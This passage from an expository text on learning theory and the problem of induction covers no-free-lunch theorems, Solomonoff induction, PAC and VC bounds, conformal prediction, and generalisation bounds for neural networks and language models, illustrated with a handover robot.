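Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether evolution is an exception, since it began with creatures that presumably knew nothing and produced creatures that learn well. Each creature in the model has a fixed rule for answering any number from 0 to 18 with a number in the same range. The population is infinite, so every rule is present from the start and mutation isn't needed. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that answer with the same number survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors answer those three correctly. But if the original population contained every rule in equal proportion, only one survivor in nineteen answers correctly when a new number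 arrives on day four, the same fraction as if no selection had taken place.

Selection does better if simple rules were more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was the case on Earth, because molecules form simple computing arrangements more readily than complicated ones. In that case, the helpful bias was already present in the starting population rather than created by selection. Quine's appeal to natural selection needs the same assumption about the starting population.

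Learning from other problems can still help, as it did with Black and colleagues' household robot. The corollary is that any justification for expecting it to help next time must include some connection between the earlier problems and the new one, and the solutions to the earlier problems don't contain that connection.

### Justification relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to treating a learner as a function from data to predictions. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and the user's assumptions go into the choice of class. Such an algorithm can't run without assumptions, so it's unfair to fault it for failing without them. We can fairly expect it to do as well as possible with whatever class the user supplies.

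In the three-bit handover example, suppose the engineers supply the class of rules that depend on at most one of the three facts. It has eight members: always let go, always hold on, and two for each fact, such as "let go if the person pulls" and "let go if the person doesn't pull". Only "let go if the person pulls" fits all five demonstrations. If the correct rule is in the class, a learner that picks the best-fitting member gets all three unseen inputs right, while one that picks the worst-fitting member chooses "let go if the person doesn't pull" and gets all three wrong. The two learners tie when their results are averaged over every conceivable labelling, but the first is clearly better relative to this class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against anti-cross-validation on the same grounds.

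Bayesian methods make the second input especially visible. The user supplies a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive, and the algorithm updates it by Bayes's rule. Without a prior, the output is undefined. If the prior expresses the user's actual beliefs, the resulting predictions are the best ones judged by those beliefs. Most practitioners choose priors partly for convenience and believe only that the truth is somewhere among the hypotheses. For them, weaker theorems show that the predictions approach the best that the class of hypotheses allows.

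This is a local view of induction, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect it with an objection the philosopher Elliott Sober made to Hume. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Similarly, the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't imply that one person is everyone's mother. Like Norton's theory, the local view leaves a regress, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have stopped.

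The counting theorem still applies after the engineers choose a class, because the algorithm and the class together are again a function from data to predictions. The data also may not reveal that they chose badly. Suppose the robot should hold on to sharp objects, such as knives, even when somebody pulls. The correct rule then depends on two facts, whether the person pulls and whether the object is sharp, so it lies outside the class. The five demonstrations would look the same, and "let go if the person pulls" would still fit them all.

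Small classes are less prone to overfitting, but size alone doesn't determine whether a class succeeds. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by returning to the numbers from 0 to 18. The class of straight lines, $a_1x + a_0$, has 361 members. So does the class of cubics of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which includes the odd rule that sends 0 to 9. If the odd rule is correct, the cubics succeed and the straight lines fail on most samples. The cubics look rigged to us because somebody built that class around the answer, but the mathematics of small classes includes no penalty for how people arrived at a class.

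### Simple rules and accessible rules

People who work with neural networks often consider the no-free-lunch theorems irrelevant, and Micah Goldblum and his co-authors defended this view in 2024. They argued that real data sets, unlike random tables, have a great deal of structure that short descriptions can capture. Networks also tend to learn rules of low complexity, though researchers dispute how far this tendency explains the networks' success. On this account, one kind of model can do well in many unrelated domains because the data have simple structure and the model tends to learn simple rules.

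Ebtekar and colleagues don't disagree, but they ask what the complexity is relative to, and why anyone should expect the match to continue. Expecting it to continue because it has held so far is an inference from earlier problems to later ones, so their corollary applies. Goldblum's account may well be correct about why learning has worked, but it's less clear that it gives the company a reason to rely on the match in a kitchen unlike any in the data.

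The most ambitious attempt to turn simplicity into a general method is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The idea is to consider every possible computer program that makes predictions, and mix their predictions with weights that favour short programs. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. To score a predictor, take the probability $p$ it gave to what actually happened and charge it $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. (Someone who always says fifty-fifty about a yes-or-no event loses one bit each time.) If program $i$ has weight $w_i$, the mix gives any sequence of events at least $w_i$ times the probability that program $i$ gives it. Taking logarithms yields

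$$\text{loss of the mix} - \text{loss of program } i \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

A rival predictor with a 1,000-bit description can therefore beat the mix by at most about 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence is. This limit requires no assumption about where the sequence came from.

However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so in a language with a short word for "grue", the grue hypothesis is the simple one. A translator lets a program in one language run in another, so the lengths of a sequence's shortest descriptions in two fixed languages differ by at most a constant, which becomes unimportant as the sequence grows. But as *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains, if we start from a particular finite sequence and then choose the languages, we can make the difference as large as we like.

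He adds that for any computable method, one can pick a language in which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore gives little guidance until someone specifies which version to approximate, and arguments for one version closely resemble arguments for a particular inductive bias. He thinks engineers would do better to ask what bias their method has and which kinds of data it suits.

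They could only approximate the ideal, because no computer can run it. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's proof that this limit is unavoidable. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next digit one that the predictor rates no more likely than the other. A computer can generate this sequence, and a program that does so would predict it perfectly, but the original predictor never gives the correct next digit a better than even chance.

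Ebtekar and colleagues try to avoid the problem of language by replacing simplicity with accessibility. They measure how hard a piece of information is to reach from where one stands. For someone with no other resources, the shortest way to specify *Hamlet* may be the whole text or a compressed copy. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. So they let every program in the mix consult everything already available, $q$, which includes existing software, data sets and programming languages. Programs that are short given $q$ get the most weight. Their main theorem bounds how far any rival program $p$ can beat this mix on data $x$:

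$$\text{loss of the mix} - \text{loss of } p \;\le\; I^q(p : x) + \text{constant},$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the amount of information about $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ doesn't. A rival with next year's sports results written into its code could win by a wide margin. But a second theorem shows that no short program can be relied on to produce such information from $q$ alone, even with the help of random numbers. Nobody could therefore have written the winning rival, except by luck.

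This settles the choice of language in one respect, because any language the engineers have is part of $q$. The contents of $q$ now play the role that the language did before, and they depend on what people happen to have found out. This dependence is acceptable if the aim is to show that the engineers could not have done much better with what they had. But the customer wants to know whether the robot will drop the knife, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that we can't be sure the world has any structure at all.

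The theorem also covers only probabilistic predictions, whereas a robot must either let go or hold on. When each decision is either right or wrong, there are sequences on which the ideal predictor errs every time, although one of the two fixed rules, "always let go" or "always hold on", would be right at least half the time. Such sequences are highly artificial, and Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a suitable bound exists for decisions too, but they haven't proved one.

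They suggest using the ideal learner to find the cause of shortcuts like the robot's. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If an ideal learner with the same data would avoid this mistake, better algorithms might help. If it would make the same mistake, the classifier had too little information. The same may be true of a robot that lets go after a second and a half, in which case it needs more information, such as demonstrations with people who are slow to get a grip.

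### Following the most successful method

Gerhard Schurz's 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved* uses a strategy that goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who gave up on proving that induction will succeed and instead tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. Schurz applies this strategy to methods for choosing among methods. Sterkenburg notes that the results Schurz relies on come from prediction with expert advice, a branch of computer science.

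Suppose $N$ methods compete over $T$ rounds, and each loses between 0 and 1 in every round. The meta-inductive learner gives method $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the method's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a positive number that controls how fast the weights shift. Each round it follows one method, chosen at random according to the weights, so its expected loss $\ell_t$ is the weighted average of theirs. The proof keeps track of $W$, the sum of the terms $e^{-\eta L_i}$:

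1. At the start every loss is zero, so $W = N$.
2. At the end, $W$ is at least $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$, because the best method's term is part of the sum.
3. Each round multiplies $W$ by at most $e^{-\eta \ell_t + \eta^2/8}$, by a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding.
4. Together these give $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}} \le N e^{-\eta L_{\text{mix}} + T\eta^2/8}$, and taking logarithms gives $L_{\text{mix}} - L_{\text{best}} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8}$.

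The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$. Dividing by $T$ then gives the shortfall per round:

$$\frac{L_{\text{mix}} - L_{\text{best}}}{T} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

For 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.011. The bound is notable as a reply to Hume because no step in its proof assumes that the future resembles the past. It holds even if an opponent picks the losses in advance to make things as hard as possible.

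The theorem guarantees that the mix does nearly as well as the best method on the list. If the best of ten release rules errs in 2% of handovers, the mix errs in at most about 3.1% on average. If the best errs in 45%, the bound is 46.1%, so the guarantee doesn't ensure a low error rate when every rule on the list is poor. After only 100 rounds, the bound still allows a gap of about 11 percentage points. The learner must also find out after each round how every method would have done, including those it didn't follow. But a robot that held on to the mug may never learn whether letting go would have been fine.

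Wolpert accepts Schurz's mathematics but not his claim to have solved Hume's problem. Averaged over all possible sequences of zeros and ones, the meta-inductive learner predicts the next digit correctly half the time, as every other learner does. This doesn't conflict with Schurz's bound, because the no-free-lunch theorem compares learners' separate averages, while the bound compares two learners on the same sequence. A learner can stay close to the best of its rivals on every sequence and still have the same average as all of them. Wolpert argues that, under the usual Bayesian theory of decisions, an advantage in same-sequence comparisons gives no reason to prefer one method to another. He also thinks the guarantee is of little use in actual science, because scientists consider only a few theories and rarely switch between them.

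He has a counterexample to the slogan that such a method succeeds whenever any method does. In it, cross-validation chooses between two simple learners, one that always predicts whichever digit has been more common and one that always predicts the other. Anti-cross-validation makes the opposite choice, and so the opposite prediction, every time. When the correct answer is always the same digit, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorem, it must therefore beat a coin toss in some other situations, and in those cross-validation does worse than a coin toss. Schurz's bound still holds, because it compares the mix only with the methods on its list, but "any method" in the slogan has to mean "any method on the list".

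The company's practical difficulty is choosing which rules to put on the list. It could install ten release rules in each robot and let their weights shift as the customer uses the robot. If one of the rules waits for a steady pull, a customer with a tremor might benefit after several hundred handovers, including some in which the robot drops her mug. If all ten rules come from the same fifty kitchens and rely on elapsed time, the mix will soon perform nearly as well as the best of them but will still drop her mugs.

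## Proofs of reliability when new cases come from the same source

The no-free-lunch theorems give equal weight to every labelling of the unseen inputs, so they give no reason to expect a learner to succeed on those inputs. Engineers can ask the narrower question of how many examples are enough when new cases come from the same distribution as the examples and the learner picks its rule from a limited hypothesis class. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what an answer to this question would have to guarantee.

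### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant's definition of a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner has two tolerances. "Probably" allows a chance $\delta$ of failure because the examples drawn may be unrepresentative, and "approximately" allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$ even after a good draw. A learner is PAC for a hypothesis class $H$ if some finite number of examples is enough for it to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule whose true error is at most $\varepsilon$. This must hold for every distribution and every choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, whichever rule in $H$ is correct. Valiant also required the learner to finish in a reasonable time.

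The number of examples needed for a finite class $H$ can be derived in four steps, assuming that one rule in $H$ is always correct and that the learner returns a rule that fits all $m$ examples.

1. Call a rule bad if its true error is above $\varepsilon$. A bad rule is right on a random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad rule is right on all $m$ of them with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
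3. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
4. This is no more than $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the handover robot registers ten yes-or-no facts, and its makers restrict its rule to a conjunction, such as "let go if the person is pulling, the object is blunt and the person is looking at it". For each fact, a conjunction can require it, require its opposite or ignore it, so the class has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ members. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $(10.99 + 3.00)/0.1$, or 140 examples. A simple program can find a suitable rule by starting with every fact and every opposite as a condition, then removing each condition violated by any example in which the operator let go.

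Increasing accuracy takes many more extra examples than increasing confidence. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement from 140 examples to 179, but reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it from 140 to 1,399. The choice of class affects the requirement even more. Ten facts allow 1,024 different inputs and therefore $2^{1024}$ different rules. If the makers admit all of them, the formula requires 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of possible inputs. A learner that admits every rule therefore gets a guarantee only when it could have memorised most of the answers.

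Marino and Tamburrini object that two of the assumptions are often unrealistic, namely that the examples are free of mistakes and that the class contains the correct rule or close approximations to it. They ask what the correct function would be for a program that learns to recognise tigers from photographs. Later versions of the theory drop both assumptions and compare the learner with the best rule in the class, even if that rule is poor. This requires more examples. For the 59,049 conjunctions, it takes 734 examples to ensure, with 95% probability, that every rule's error on the training examples is within ten percentage points of its true error.

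Marino and Tamburrini also cite a 1988 result by Leonard Pitt and Valiant as showing that even some simple classes are not PAC-learnable. The class contains rules made of two conjunctions joined by "or", such as "let go if the person is pulling and the object is blunt, or if the person says 'got it' and is standing". But the result rules out only a fast program that must give its answer in this same form, and it depends on a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. The class has at most $3^{20}$ members, so 250 examples provide enough data.

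A learner that may answer in another form avoids the difficulty. The rule above is equivalent to four conditions that must all hold:

- the person is pulling or says "got it"
- the person is pulling or is standing
- the object is blunt or the person says "got it"
- the object is blunt or the person is standing

Every rule in Pitt and Valiant's class can be translated in this way. Ten facts yield 200 "or" conditions with one or two parts, and the earlier program for striking out conditions also works on this longer list. The larger class needs 1,417 examples instead of 250, so the company would have to collect more data to gain speed. The result limits some programs, but it doesn't show that a robot can't learn such rules.

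### Infinite classes and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem

Most practical classes are infinite. The rule "let go if the pull is stronger than $t$" has a version for every number $t$, so $\ln|H|$ is infinite and the formula is useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already solved this problem in 1971 by counting the different ways a class can label a finite set of inputs.

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules produce every possible labelling of that set. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The threshold rules shatter any single pull, because some thresholds are below it and others above. They don't shatter two different pulls, because no threshold rule lets go at the weaker one and holds on at the stronger one. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many of them. The class of rules that compare a weighted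 sum of ten sensor readings with a threshold has VC dimension 11. The sine curves that served as a counterexample to Popper's parameter counting have infinite VC dimension, so they count as flexible by this measure, though not by their number of parameters.

For a single rule fixed in advance, the law of large numbers already ensures that the error rate on a growing sample approaches the true error. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* explains, this isn't enough for a learner, which chooses its rule after seeing the examples and may choose one that the sample happens to flatter. The learner needs a law that applies to all the rules in the class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that such a law holds for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. In one common version, with VC dimension $d$ and $m$ examples, every rule in the class satisfies

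$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2m/d)+1) + \ln(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the ten weighted readings, 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.13. If $d$ is as large as $m$, it is above 1, and the bound is *vacuous*, because everybody knew already that the error rate was below 100%.

The theorem limits the gap between training error and true error, but both can be high. Suppose the makers allow only two rules, "always let go" and "always hold on", and letting go is correct in 60% of cases. This class has VC dimension 1, and with 5,000 examples the gap is at most about five percentage points. The learner will almost certainly pick "always let go", with a training error near 40%, and will then be wrong in 40% of new cases.

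The true error of the chosen rule is the error of the best rule in the class plus the amount by which the chosen rule does worse than the best. A richer class tends to reduce the first part and increase the second. The theorem limits only the second part, and the first depends on how well the makers understood the task when they chose the class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that a small gap between training error and true error is still useful, because the makers will probably notice a bad class from its high training error. The makers can also consider a series of increasingly rich classes and choose the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the richness of its class. Vapnik called this structural risk minimisation, and it gives a mathematical reason for the common practice of giving up some fit to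 keep a model simple.

### Testing on held-back examples

Engineers who hold back a test set need none of this theory about classes. They fix the rule first and look at the test examples afterwards, so they have only one rule to worry about. With $n$ independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$|\text{test error} - \text{true error}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. It is the same for a rule with two parameters and for a network with a trillion, and the engineers don't have to understand how the rule works or why learning produced it.

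The home robot's makers held back a thousand handovers for testing, which gives a margin of 4.3 points. The robot's 1.2% test error therefore implies a true error of at most 5.5%. Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account that errors were rare, so an exact calculation for twelve errors in a thousand gives a narrower range, from about 0.6% to 2.1%.

Both calculations require independent cases from the distribution the claim is about. In a test on ten held-back kitchens with a hundred handovers each, the independent units are the kitchens. The formula therefore applies to the average error per kitchen, with $n = 10$, and gives a margin of 43 percentage points. The same thousand recordings can thus support a fairly precise claim about familiar kitchens but almost no claim about unfamiliar ones, even if the makers chose all their kitchens at random from the world's kitchens.

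The formula also fails if the engineers use the test set to improve the rule. If they write down 1,000 versions in advance, test them all on the 10,000 cases and ship the best, the margin has to cover all 1,000 versions, but it grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. If they instead design each version after learning whether the previous one beat its predecessor, up to $2^{1000}$ different versions could arise over 1,000 rounds, and a margin that covers all of them is 19 points. This is a worst case, and real engineering may be far from it, but the proof no longer supports the 1.4-point margin.

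### Serious errors and individual cases

Because an error rate counts a splash of tea and a dropped knife alike, the makers could instead score each error by severity and test the average score. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is then proportional to the highest possible score. If a splash scores 1 and a dropped knife 10,000, a test on 10,000 handovers determines the average score per handover only to within about 136. A robot that drops a knife in one handover out of a hundred has an average score of about 100, so the test could not use this margin to distinguish it from a robot that never drops one. Sharper formulas for rare events would distinguish the two robots, but they also require very many failure-free trials when the tolerable failure rate is low.

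These guarantees also don't cover any single case, such as how the robot will do with the customer who has a tremor. *Conformal prediction* appears to cover single cases, because it attaches a range to each prediction. Suppose the robot predicts how many seconds a person will need to get a firm hold. Its makers test the finished predictor on a thousand handovers held back from training, record how far off it was each time, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, they take the 951st error, say 0.8 seconds, and the robot reports every later prediction as a range of 0.8 seconds either way.

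If the new handover comes from the same source as the thousand, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking (ties aside), so it is among the first 951 with probability $951/1001$, just over 95%. The proof holds for any predictor and any distribution, though a poor predictor gives wide ranges. The method also works for choices between actions, where the robot reports a set of actions instead of a range. If the set contains both "let go" and "hold on", the robot has a reason to abstain.

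But the 95% is again an average over customers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. The same could happen to people with a tremor, who account for 1.2% of handovers.

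Barber and colleagues credit Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) with proving that no useful method provides the stronger guarantee of 95% coverage for every input without assumptions about the distribution. When no exact input has a positive probability, as with continuous measurements such as the angle of a wrist, any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length at almost every input.

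Goodman's construction helps to explain why. A finite sample is unlikely to contain the customer's exact measurements, or any within a small enough distance of them, so the data can't rule out a world in which people with almost the same measurements behave completely differently from everyone else. A method that guarantees coverage in every world has to allow for this one, so its range must include practically everything. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by restating coverage at each input as average coverage over another set of distributions.

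Barber and colleagues study a compromise that requires 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall. If a group containing a tenth or more of the population had a miss rate above 5%, that group alone would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. They prove that no method does essentially better than this crude one, measured by the average length of the ranges.

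For groups as small as the people with a tremor, the crude method needs 99.94% coverage overall. The company would need at least 1,666 held-back handovers to get a finite range, but it has only a thousand.

Reliability within groups is easier to guarantee if the makers name the groups in advance. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as perhaps the simplest way to relax the demand. The makers could compute a separate range from handovers to people with a tremor, but they would need at least 19 such handovers. The thousand held-back handovers include only twelve, so they would have to record more, which is easy once they recognise the need. Barber and colleagues show that the width of the ranges also depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers later methods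 that look for regions of poor coverage and adjust the ranges there.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses two standard inequalities to show that the average guarantee alone still gives some information about individuals. By the simpler one, if ranges miss in 5% of cases overall, at most a tenth of customers can face a miss rate of 50% or more, though the company still has to find out which customers these are.

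### Networks that fit random labels

The VC bound explains why some learners do as well on new cases as on their training examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) showed that the bound doesn't explain the success of ordinary neural networks. The researchers replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Then they trained several common networks on the result.

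The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on test images, because the labels had no relation to the images. The same networks, trained by the same method on the true labels, reached a low training error and a low test error. An explanation of good generalisation that mentions only the architecture, its size and the training method would therefore also apply to the random labels, where the networks did not generalise.

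A class that can fit almost any labelling of its training set has a capacity about as large as that set, which makes the VC bound vacuous. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment also rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the huge class the network could represent. If it did, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels too, and because random labels can't be predicted, the networks would have shown a high training error on them.

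Zhang and his co-authors also switched off three techniques that engineers use to discourage overfitting: training on altered copies of the images, pulling the weights towards zero, and disabling random parts of the network during training. Without them, the networks did slightly worse on the true labels but still very well. Structural risk minimisation therefore can't explain this either, because the networks weren't giving up any fit to the training data.

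The mismatch is easy to see when the recordings are noisy. Suppose operators unpredictably release the object at the wrong moment in 3% of handovers, so even the best possible rule disagrees with 3% of the recordings. A network that fits every training example has a training error of zero, but its true error on recordings of this kind is at least 3%. The gap stays at least three percentage points however many handovers the company collects, so no correct theorem can imply that it shrinks to zero.

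In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and co-authors described a related pattern they called "double descent". They increased the capacity of several kinds of learner, including neural networks and decision trees, and measured the test error at each size. The error first fell and then rose, as the classical trade-off predicts. It peaked around the point where the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point the error fell again, even below its earlier minimum.

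A model that is barely large enough to fit every example has few ways to do so, and may have to use a contorted one. A much larger model has many ways, some of them smoother, and training may favour the smoother ones. In 2023, Alicia Curth and co-authors disputed part of the finding, arguing that the curves for several of these learners have the classical shape when capacity is measured better. They did not address deep networks.

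All of this is consistent with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work. A finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a learner without such a guarantee may still do well on the distributions it is used on. The networks' success on natural images depends on the properties of those images as well as on the networks.

### Bounds from compression

A newer family of bounds uses what the network actually learned instead of everything it could have learned. In the proof for finite classes, every rule got an equal share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. Engineers may also divide it unequally, provided that they do so before they see the data. If rule $h$ gets the share $P(h)$, and the shares add up to no more than 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule satisfies

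$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If one rule gets the whole share, the bound is the one-sided version of the held-out test bound. A popular choice is to give larger shares to rules with shorter descriptions, about $2^{-b}$ for a rule that a compression program can store in $b$ bits. A network with billions of weights can then have a useful bound if it fits its data and compresses well.

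What counts as "well" depends on the number of examples. With the company's 5,000 handovers, the square root is below 0.1 only if the whole rule fits into about 140 bits, or roughly seventeen letters of text. *PAC-Bayes* bounds relax this requirement by letting the learner return a probability distribution over rules. The penalty in these bounds grows as the distribution moves further from $P$, and it is smaller if many neighbouring settings of the weights work equally well.

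According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound of this kind for neural networks in 2017. By 2022, researchers could bound the error of one image classifier at 40.9% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is informative, but it is too loose to be a good reason for choosing a classifier.

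*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, which had seemed out of reach because these models have even more weights. The paper treated each training document as one independent example. Because there are far fewer documents than weights, the models had to be compressed so much that they wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, instead counted tokens as data points. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. Those in the same document depend on each other, so the usual proof doesn't apply. They replaced it with an inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on earlier ones. This let them use 1.2 trillion data points and publicly available models whose weights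 had only been rounded to about two bits each.

| Model | Bound on next-token error |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 99.99% |

The largest model has the weakest bound because its description is longest. At two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 billion bits to describe, and the square root in the bound comes to about six percentage points. For a model with 70 billion weights, it comes to about twenty. Ranking the models by their bounds therefore gives the wrong order for how well they predict text.

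Lotfi and colleagues also note that their bound covers only the contexts in the data, with a fresh next token drawn for each, and not new contexts. They argue that the quantity it bounds is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts, and because it correlates very closely with the results of GPT-2 models of different sizes on other tasks. But that correlation comes from one small family of models, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a conversation unlike any in the data.

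In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues obtained bounds that improve as models grow. They studied the Pythia models after each had seen about twenty tokens per weight, roughly the most efficient use of a given amount of computing. At this ratio, larger models have tighter bounds because their losses vary less from token to token and rounding their weights does less harm.

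In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, and the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most about 1.8 nats higher. (A nat is a unit of information, and a loss of $k$ nats corresponds to choosing among $e^k$ equally likely tokens.) The model is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven in training and a vocabulary of 50,000.

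Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they bound only the average loss on single tokens, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more. They infer from the shape of the training curve that large models contain relatively little information, but say they can't explain why the curve has that shape.

Engineers who search for a better prompt without changing a language model's weights choose from a much smaller class. But twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 still allow so many prompts that, with equal shares for all of them and a thousand examples, the margin is 33 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, which favour some prompts over others from the start.

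A plain held-out test is better than all these bounds for certifying a finished system, and it gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points after 10,000 independent cases. The bounds are mainly useful for explaining why networks work on new cases, since they show that a network which fits its data and compresses well can't be relying on memorisation alone.

### The dispute about simplicity

Many researchers, including Goldblum and his co-authors, explain the success of large networks by saying that training tends to find a simple rule among those that fit the data perfectly, and that simple rules generalise. Researchers have proved the first part for linear models. When many settings of the weights fit the data, the usual training method, from a suitable starting point, finds the setting with the smallest overall size of weights. For deep networks, researchers have proposed that training favours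 smooth rules or rules with short descriptions.

Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin explain how a rule can fit noisy data without harming its predictions. They split the learned function into a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise at the training points and hardly affects the predictions elsewhere. They worked this out for linear models and simplified two-layer networks.

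Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training has some preference for simple rules but object to the second part of the explanation, that simple rules generalise. In the classical theorem that connects simplicity with generalisation, simplicity is a property of the class of rules. The guarantee for a small class holds however complicated its individual rules are, and it doesn't assume that the world is simple. In the new explanations, an individual rule is simple because it is smooth or has a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property with generalisation in a comparable way. They conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an established principle. Whether a rule has a short description also depends on the language used to describe it, as the grue hypothesis showed.

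Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the compression bounds are not such a theorem, even though they apply to individual rules and favour those with short descriptions. The bound holds for any division of the shares, including one that favours bizarre rules, and it is tight only if a rule that fits the data happens to have a large share. The mathematics does not imply that a short rule will fit photographs of frogs.

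They are right about this if the aim is to explain why networks generalise. Saying that networks found a short rule that fits doesn't explain why there was one to find. The objection is weaker when a compression bound is used as evidence about a particular network. Its engineers don't need to assume that a short rule exists, because they can compress the trained network and measure how long the result is. If it is long, the bound is loose but still true.

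Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to fill the gap without endorsing any of them. The first is to assume that the world as a whole is simple, which they find hard to believe at that level of generality. The second is to point to how people collect, sort and standardise data, which may leave simple patterns for a network to learn. The third is to look for structure in each domain that suits the networks used there. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for instance, argue that natural images have characteristic statistical regularities across scales, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and co-authors found that a common type of network has a bias towards simplicity that is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for data in tables.

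The third approach is close to Norton's view that facts about a domain justify an induction. It also makes the explanation harder to apply to other domains, because what researchers have established about photographs may not hold for the forces on a robot's gripper. The robot's makers do not need an explanation as long as its cases come from the same source as the test, because the held-out bound does not require one. When the source changes, that bound no longer applies, and they need to know which regularities the network relies on and whether they still hold.

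## Proofs about changed conditions and about systems that act

The guarantees for new cases from the same source no longer hold when the robot moves to a home where people pull, grip or hesitate differently. The company can still record what the robot's sensors register there, even if nobody has worked out the correct action for each moment. In this situation, which researchers call *domain adaptation*, the learner has inputs with correct actions from the old conditions but only inputs from the new ones.

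### A bound on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule can do after such a change. For every rule $h$ in the hypothesis class,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the rule's true error in the old conditions, which the company can estimate with held-back examples.

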